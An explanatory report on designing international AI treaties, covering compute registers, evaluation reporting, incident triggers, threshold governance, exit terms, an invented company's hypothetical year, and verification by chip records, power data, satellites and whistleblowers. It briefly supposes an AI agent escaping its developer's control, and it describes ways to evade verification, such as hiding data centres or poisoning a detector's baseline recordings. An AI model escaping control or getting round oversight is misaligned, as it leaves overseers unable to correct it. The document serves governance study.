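| Evaluation results | What the model can do, and how the company tested it | At agreed points during training |
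| Safeguards | How the company guards against misuse, theft and loss of control | With each new model, and after major changes |
| Internal use | Which unreleased models the company already uses, and for what | Every three months |
| Incidents | What happened and whether it could spread | Within days |

Computing capacity and training runs are the easiest to quantify. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and governments must update it at least every 90 days. They must also report any training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations before it starts, and hand over the training code. The draft bans larger runs and doesn't require reports on smaller ones.

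There is little agreement on where to set such thresholds. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. A low threshold catches more of the dangerous models, but reviewers also have to read many reports on harmless ones.

Evaluation results are harder to interpret. Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe, and a small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, says that a bad score is more informative than a good one. A model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide a beginner through the laboratory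 work. Reviewers can therefore learn little from a score unless they also know what the test involved and how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model.

A developer could also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below a level the regulator has set. This makes the developer responsible for showing that the model is safe. But reviewers need much longer to check an argument for weak points than to compare a score with a threshold.

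### Who reads the reports and who checks them

The strongest evidence that review changes conduct comes from countries where campaigners and journalists could use the reports. Nobody would want to publish a model's training code or a test that explains how to attack a power grid, however. The treaty could give different readers different amounts of detail:

- The public would see the approximate size of each run, a summary of the tests and the number of incidents.
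- Governments would also see the register of chips and the full test scores.
- Only reviewers would see the code, the model itself and the most dangerous test material.

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have its international agency keep information about a declared training run confidential unless it found a violation. The agency would then give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. Companies might be more candid with the agency as a result, but outsiders would have almost no information with which to challenge a company or a lax reviewer.

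Scholefield and colleagues divide the checking between public and private bodies. Government institutes whose staff have security clearance would run the tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit a company's security and risk management. The institutes would probably have to accept each other's results, because each may get full access only to models made in its own country. In early 2025 China had no official national institute for this, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

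Past treaties offer some support for a permanent international body. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties for *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (2026). International organisations provided the inspectors in 47.4% of the multilateral cases and 4.9% of the bilateral ones. Two states can inspect each other, but this becomes unmanageable with dozens. A neutral body's findings are also harder for a rival to dismiss as political. The study came out of the same short research sprint as Tefera and colleagues' count of arms control agreements, so its percentages are best treated as rough.

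### The timing problem

One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated in 2026 that this length doubles about every four months. METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months.

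| Time since governments set a rule | Growth if the length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 35-fold |
| 5 years | About 33,000-fold | 380-fold |

These figures are extrapolations, and nobody knows whether either trend will continue. If models can do one-hour tasks today, then on the faster trend, in five years they would be able to do tasks that take about 16 working years, which is not a serious forecast. The trends show only that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly. Even on the slower trend, a rule that governments revisit every five years, like a commitment made at an NPT conference, would be badly out of date before they met again.

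Thresholds based on computing power also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and leaving those below 10²² unmonitored. They cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need about 10²³ in two years and less than 10²² in a little over four, when a company could train it without telling anyone.

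Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the number of calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, which they admit is controversial. Such a restriction would be much harder to define than a limit on calculations.

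#### How short the cycle should be

When governments adopt a rule, the information behind it is already some months old. If turning data into a decision takes *L* months, and the next decision comes *T* months later, the data will be *T* + *L* months old by then.

If governments meet once a year and reviewers need six months to prepare, the data behind the current rule are 18 months old by the next decision. In that time, the tasks AI can do become 23 times as long on the faster trend and six times as long on the slower one. If governments decide every three months and reviewers take two months to prepare, the data are at most five months old, and the tasks become 2.4 or 1.6 times as long.

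This favours short cycles, but not full reviews every quarter. Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have a backlog even though governments report only every two years. Quarterly reports would be manageable if they contained only a few figures and came from the small number of companies that train the largest models. A yearly conference could review safeguards and the treaty's wider purposes.

Even a three-month reporting cycle is too slow for a sudden jump in ability or an agent that escapes its developer's control, so the treaty would also need to require immediate reports of such events. Reviewers could still use the routine reports to notice an event that a company had failed to report.

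### What should trigger a report

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident has become too serious for one country to handle alone. It proposes common criteria that leave each government free to decide how to respond.

A trigger works only if someone can tell that it has been met. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* applied eight criteria to ten incidents and found that each criterion depends on clear definitions and available data. The trigger fails if the definition leaves out an event or if nobody required to report the event has the data, as in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that the definitions must cover patterns of incidents as well as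 single events, since several minor failures in different countries may have the same cause.

It helps to settle the definitions early. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents, in a scheme that borrows from American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Companies have an incentive to define incidents narrowly, so a treaty would need a common minimum definition. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends preparing treaty texts before a crisis, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, and setting in advance the conditions under which governments take emergency decisions.

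Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some triggers to be automatic, such as an unexplained anomaly in a country's use of computing power. They observe that states are reluctant to accuse a country backed by a great power. States have never used the challenge inspections available under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that a procedure may never be used if it requires an accusation.

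Josephine Schwab, who worked on the escalation criteria with Gomez and colleagues, has studied such triggers in past arms control. She asked whether nuclear agreements have a distinctive design that could be transferred to AI. Her sample contains agreements since 1963 on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons that the United States, Russia or China signed. This is a sensible way to study what great powers will accept, which matters because a serious AI treaty would need at least two of them. But it leaves out environmental treaties, including the Paris Agreement, whose compliance committee can open a case without an accuser. Schwab also points out that AI is harder to inspect physically than weapons are, so a trigger that relied on inspectors noticing something may not work for AI.

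False alarms are another problem. Suppose national authorities are told of 200 incidents in a year, and five need an international response. A trigger that catches four of those five but also flags a tenth of the other 195 would send the secretariat about 24 cases, only four of which need that response. A trigger should therefore usually open a quick inquiry rather than stop a company's work.

### Who can change the limits

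Scholefield and colleagues would let the government institutes set the computing threshold and revise it. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the governments would have to stop its development. Experts could act faster than a conference, but officials few voters have heard of would then control a major industry. The recommendations do not cover what happens if an American and a Chinese institute disagree, and they include neither a review conference nor an exit clause.

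The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gives different bodies different powers:

- The agency's director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it.
- The council of 15 governments tries to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decides by majority vote.
- A conference of all parties meets at least once a year and can revise the treaty's technical annexes on the council's recommendation.
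- Every three years a review conference examines whether the treaty is achieving its purpose.
- An amendment to the main text fails if any party votes against it.

This resembles the Montreal Protocol's division between adjustments and amendments. But the council would have a great deal of power, because with a quorum of ten, a majority of six governments could change a threshold against the wishes of both the United States and China. Those two countries would probably not join on such terms, or would ignore the vote.

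Scher and colleagues avoid this by starting with a council of only the United States and China, which could later admit other members. They argue that the agreement is easier to adapt when few governments must approve changes. With two members, however, each could presumably block the other, and other countries would be asked to accept limits they had no vote on.

### Relaxing the limits and leaving the treaty

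Rules on AI may also become too strict, for example if researchers find reliable ways to control powerful models. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits they propose until, among other conditions, a research field has been successfully solving AI control problems for years and there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They expect this could take decades.

Finke found that none of the treaties he surveyed, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. He compares several possible conditions for AI. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to how dangerous AI is by then. A period without serious incidents is also easy to measure, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one. Progress in safety research and in society's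 ability to cope with AI would track the danger best, but experts do not yet agree on how to measure it.

He proposes postponing the question. The agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

This plan is vulnerable to deadlock. If the limits lapse when governments fail to agree, a government that wants them gone only has to reject every proposal until the five years are up. Finke also warns that companies may prepare for a burst of development if they expect the agreement to expire. Keeping the limits in force until governments agreed to relax them would remove this incentive, but it would let the most cautious government veto any relaxation, and fewer governments would sign.

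The proposals also differ on how much notice a government must give before leaving the treaty. Finke suggests four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He worries that a country outside the treaty could build one while the members were still bound. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires 12 months and treats the departing country as the danger. That country must disable its large chip clusters or place them under the agency's control before it leaves. Other parties may still use sabotage or military force if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence.

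Few governments would join a treaty on those terms unless they already believed that superintelligence threatened their survival. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Schwab suggests milder penalties for leaving, such as losing access to other members' markets. Such penalties resemble the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, but they would not deter a country with a large enough market of its own.

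### A hypothetical year

In the example below, the company, Northlake, and all the dates and figures are invented. Its treaty requires reports on training runs above 10²⁵ calculations and takes its 30-day and 24-hour limits from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | Northlake tells its government and the treaty's secretariat that it plans a run of 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. |
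| 10 February | The secretariat has not objected within 30 days, which counts as approval, so the run starts. |
| 31 March | The quarterly figures arrive. Northlake's cloud provider has recorded 25% more computing than planned. Northlake shows that it had to repeat a failed stage. |
| 15 May | In a scheduled test, the unfinished model breaks into a well-defended network without help. This is one of the treaty's triggers. |
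| 18 May | Northlake reports the result within the 72-hour deadline. The national institute starts to repeat the test. |
| 20 June | The institute confirms the result. The secretariat pauses the run until Northlake protects the model better against theft. It also lowers the reporting threshold to 5 × 10²⁴ for 30 days, so that competitors must declare smaller runs. |
| 8 July | Northlake has improved its security and resumes the run. |
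| 19 July | After 24 hours without consensus, the council votes 9 to 5, with one abstention, to keep the lower threshold until the conference. |
| 30 September | Northlake's quarterly report discloses that its staff have used the model since August. Reviewers send their draft findings to the government, which has a month to comment. |
| 5 November | The secretariat publishes a summary. |
| 16 November | The yearly conference opens. Governments question Northlake's government and vote to make the lower threshold and the new security rules permanent. |

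The secretariat acts 36 days after the test, and the conference opens after 185 days. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by less than a quarter before the secretariat acts but almost triples before the conference opens. The council and the secretariat therefore do the urgent work. The conference gives their decisions political backing and lets other governments ask questions in public, which the council could not easily do in July.

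### Where the year could stall

#### Trade secrets

Northlake might refuse on 10 January to hand over its training code because a reviewer could later work for a competitor or secretly pass the code to a foreign government. If the dispute went to court, the training run could finish before anyone had reviewed the plan.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft offers a partial remedy for the data used in training. Reviewers examine the data under supervision, a log records who has looked at what, and the agency must prevent copying. Northlake could demand the same treatment for its code. The drawback is that nobody else can repeat the analysis. Other governments have to trust the reviewers' conclusion without seeing the evidence, and will probably not find out if the reviewers miss something.

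#### Security classification

By May the model can attack computer networks, so Northlake's government may classify the test. Officials could then refuse to tell the secretariat how the model broke in, or even that it did. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, expects some evaluations to remain classified and scientists to standardise others for open international use.

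Governments could agree in advance on the test and the limit a model must not exceed. The national institute would then run the test with security-cleared staff and report only whether the model had exceeded the limit. Scholefield and colleagues point to joint tests by the American and British institutes of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as evidence that institutes in different countries can work together. But those governments are close allies. China would have to accept an American institute's word about an American company, and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese companies. This arrangement would therefore keep the review on schedule but lose much of the reassurance it is meant to provide.

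#### Too few reviewers

The hardest shortage to fix may be that of qualified reviewers. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years. Reviewers of AI would also have to keep learning, because the systems they examine change substantially every six to 24 months.

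A staff shortage would make the 30-day rule dangerous, because the run gets approved by default if nobody has time to read Northlake's plan. The draft lets the agency extend the deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeal, but an understaffed agency could then hold up a company for months without having found anything wrong.

Paying reviewers more is the most direct remedy. Salaries for sixty reviewers would cost $7.8 million a year at $130,000 each, and $30 million at $500,000. The higher figure is small compared with the revenue of the companies they would review, but it is about three times the IPCC's entire budget, which governments have just spent months arguing over. A levy on developers could cover the cost, provided the companies had no say in how the agency spent the money.

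Accredited private auditors could do the routine work, as Scholefield and colleagues suggest, so that public reviewers could concentrate on the most dangerous models. But an auditor that depends on a few AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. The secretariat could choose the auditor and repeat a sample of the audits itself, but that would require some of the experts it lacks. It could also raise the reporting threshold to reduce the number of reviews, but smaller runs would then go unreported while better training methods made the resulting models more capable.

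## Whether review can work for AI without inspection

Northlake, the invented company in the example above, reported truthfully all year. A real company that expected a great advantage from a more capable model might hide the training run, and its government might help. Researchers disagree about how useful reports are in that case, and some doubt that arms control is the right precedent for AI at all.

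### The case for starting with reports

Governments may agree to reports long before they agree to inspections. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former American official Chris McGuire suggests that the results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations now allow. A demand to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would probably end the talks.

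Even an incident channel would make both governments do work that inspectors would later need. Both still need better domestic reporting rules. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that they would also have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably appoint technical staff to do it. Inspectors would likewise need an agreed definition of a violation and officials on the other side who understand the data.

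An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above a certain size and cloud companies to report very large computing clusters. The new administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, takes the order as evidence that such reporting is feasible, although nobody tested whether the figures were complete or accurate.

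Supporters can also hope that employees and journalists will contradict false reports, as campaign groups do under the torture convention, at least in countries where people can speak freely.

### The case for inspecting from the start

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state may refuse to limit its own AI development if it cannot trust its rivals to do the same. A treaty that relied on reports alone would then attract only promises that required little of the states that made them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) warns that enforcing rules without verification invites covert evasion, as the Soviet returns on biological weapons showed.

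Existing AI rules have the same weakness. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own computing figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

Discovering a violation late may also be of little use with AI. Inspectors can watch a state destroy its nerve agents, but a company that had trained a dangerous model could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a single small cluster can run it. Inspectors therefore have their best chance before or during training.

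Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a ban on large training runs. Such a ban needs very reliable checks. Barnett accepts that close monitoring of chips matters less for rules based on legal liability or on reports about safety frameworks. His argument is therefore much stronger for a treaty that forbids some training runs than for one that calls for companies to share test results.

### The case against the arms control model

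*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and lists the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Companies do much of the AI research, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala favour inspection but concede that violations would be harder to identify for AI than for chemical weapons. Sarin has no civilian use, so an inspector who finds it has found a violation. But a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so the inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and two honest inspectors could disagree.

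The ease of copying AI models weakens the comparison further. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Unlike a missile, which needs a large truck, a trained model can be sent out of a building over a cable. Checking what people do with finished models would also take far more inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such checks would give high confidence only if they covered virtually all the relevant clusters, because running a model takes so few chips.

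An alternative is to treat AI like other commercial products. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act draws on product safety law, which lets a regulator examine what a company sells. But that requires a government with authority over the company, and no such authority exists between the United States and China.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that researchers also use it to learn what is likely to fail. In 1946 the United States proposed handing its nuclear monopoly to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Even if chips have little in common with uranium, China might see a freeze on AI training the same way while American companies are ahead.

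The objection about copying is convincing for finished models but weaker for large training runs, which need chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

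### How much a secret run would gain

The simple model of compliance described earlier depends on what a government gains by cheating. Nobody can measure that gain for a secret training run, so each side relies on its own forecast of what AI will be able to do.

The gain could be very large if the model could do AI research itself. Barnett expects that such a model could quickly find better training methods without another large training run that inspectors could notice. A lead of a few months might then grow.

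Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The philosopher Toby Ord, as summarised by Hatz, expects the key ideas behind advanced AI to leak at a similar rate, which would keep rival teams close behind. But the Soviet Union still needed four years after the first American nuclear test to carry out its own, and four years is a very long lead in AI.

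The gain from concealment also depends on the rule. A company that hides a bad test result might avoid a delay and some embarrassment, while a state that hides a forbidden training run might hope for a lasting military advantage. People disagree about inspection partly because they have different treaties in mind, and modest checks could be enough for a treaty about test results.

### What outsiders could find

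Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made an early list of ten methods, grouped by how much cooperation they need. States can use satellites, customs records and whistleblowers without the suspect's permission. Inspectors need to be let in, and automatic reports from chips need agreed rules on how companies design them. Four of the main sources of evidence have different blind spots:

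| Source | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the records began |
| Power data | Large sites that draw power day and night, and possibly disguised training at known sites | Small sites and those with their own power supply |
| Site visits | How many chips a data centre holds | Undeclared sites, and past training if the chips keep no reliable logs |
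| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites, false reports and the purpose of a project | Small, loyal teams, and staff whom the state keeps from talking |

#### Hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten report that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal where the chips are, and a public catalogue of the largest data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. They think further research could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for.

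Satellites can find a site with 10,000 chips fairly reliably if nobody tries to hide it, because the site needs unusually large cooling equipment for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. The next table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take at hidden sites. It assumes that each chip does about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of the top speed of an H100.

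| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites would therefore help somewhat in enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law. They would help little with the ban above 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues propose, because a site that looks like a supermarket from above could perform that many calculations in a month.

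A determined state could hide more. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping heat into a lake or the sea, and placing the data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that some aircraft carriers' reactors can supply that much. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult but could not be ruled out.

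The evidence on what satellites can detect is limited. The 10,000-chip figure comes from one public study, whose software found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

#### Known sites

Inspectors at a declared data centre must work out what its chips are doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, showed that the power draw of a single chip can reveal that it is being used for training. They disguised training in four ways and kept each disguise out of the data used to prepare the detector. The detector still caught the training at least 99% of the time for three of the four disguises.

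Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method closer to checking a report. He recorded the electric current while one chip did the work its operator had declared, and flagged anything that looked different. The method detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work alone.

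At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate is based on only one alarm, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once, but they would then miss smaller runs.

The operator can also interfere at the start, by tampering with the recordings of supposedly honest work that the detector learns from. When Kimpson mixed some training into these recordings, the detector could learn to accept training and later miss it without any sign of a fault.

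Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. The undetectable share fell to about 6% if inspectors could repeat the declared work themselves and the operator accepted tight restrictions. Both of Kimpson's studies rely on a declaration for comparison, so inspectors using these methods would also need self-reports.

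Chips that counted their own calculations securely would be more useful, but they don't exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, states that don't trust the sensors could switch chips off and let rivals confirm that the chips stay off, but those states would lose the use of the chips.

#### People

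Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. Scher and colleagues include ways for insiders to report violations because they do not expect satellites and other remote methods to catch every dangerous violation. Rewards can encourage insiders to come forward. The American securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that follow, and three people shared $83 million for exposing how Merrill Lynch, a bank, misused customers' money.

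Baker and colleagues consider such programmes nearly ready to use, but find their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A company with thousands of staff would find it hard to hide a large run for long, but a military laboratory might manage it, and a government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that people with information don't have to approach inspectors first.

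### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers so that no government has to accuse another. The triggers are part of a larger inspection system. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when a government asked or the data looked odd. A trigger would give inspectors the right to carry out a challenge inspection.

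A right to inspect would not help if the host refused to let inspectors in. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) stresses that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates can report a violation but rely on governments to punish it, and that Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. A great power that would resent an accusation may also refuse an automatic inspection.

The Uppsala plan borrows from the nuclear test ban treaty's organisation, whose network of 337 facilities monitors the world for explosions. Governments receive the data without having to accuse anyone. But under that treaty a government must still request an on-site inspection, and 30 of the 51 members of the executive council must approve it. The Uppsala plan would automate that decision too.

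They leave open how sensitive the triggers should be, which matters because computing is much harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. Many lawful sites draw ten megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that level, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw far more.

Suppose there are 1,000 lawful sites and one hidden training site. If the network wrongly flags 2% of the lawful sites each year, it raises 20 false alarms. If it has an 80% chance of catching the hidden site, only about 4% of its alarms will be real on average.

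Now suppose inspectors visit only when independent chip records also look suspicious. If the records wrongly flag 5% of lawful sites and have an 80% chance of flagging the hidden one, false alarms fall to one a year and about 39% of alarms will be real. But the chance of missing the hidden site rises from 20% to 36%. (All of these rates are invented, since nobody has tested such a network.)

Twenty visits a year would not be many for an inspectorate, but each might needlessly expose trade secrets or a military site. A safer first response would be to ask for an explanation within a few days, and visit only if the answer didn't fit the data. But this would give a government with something to hide time to shut the site down.

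### Whether reporting leads to inspection

European military agreements are the best support for beginning with reports. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 governments agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, and could choose to invite observers. In Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 and gave each other a right of inspection that the host could not refuse. The following year, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

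The Stockholm negotiators could build on definitions from eleven years of notices. But the Soviet Union had long rejected inspections on its territory as spying, and accepted them only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The notices probably helped mainly because they were already in place when Soviet policy changed.

A 1974 American–Soviet treaty limited the size of underground nuclear tests. Both governments said they would respect the limit, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990, after they had added on-site measurements. The United States had refused to ratify it without better verification, which helped bring about those measurements. This supports the case for insisting on inspection before making a commitment.

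Other reporting schemes never gained inspectors. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had been exchanging reporting forms for 14 years when the United States rejected the protocol that would have added visits. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has collected voluntary reports on arms transfers since the early 1990s. It still cannot verify them, and fewer governments report now than in its best years. It is hard to show that reporting took the place of inspection in either case, since the governments that opposed visits had other reasons for doing so.

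States can also lose inspections they already have. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty six months later, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies*. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to verify this.

These are a handful of well-known cases, so they can't show how often reporting leads to inspection. They suggest that governments accept inspectors when their interests change, and that practice in reporting isn't enough on its own.

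There may not be time for another 11 years of practice with AI. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and would then fit in a site that satellites might miss. At the highest rate Barnett cites, a factor of 60 a year, the same drop would take about seven months.

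This is a strong objection to delaying inspection, but it isn't a reason to delay reporting. Governments could start a shared register of chips before they agree to let anyone into a data centre. Inspectors may later have to look for every chip sold before the register exists.
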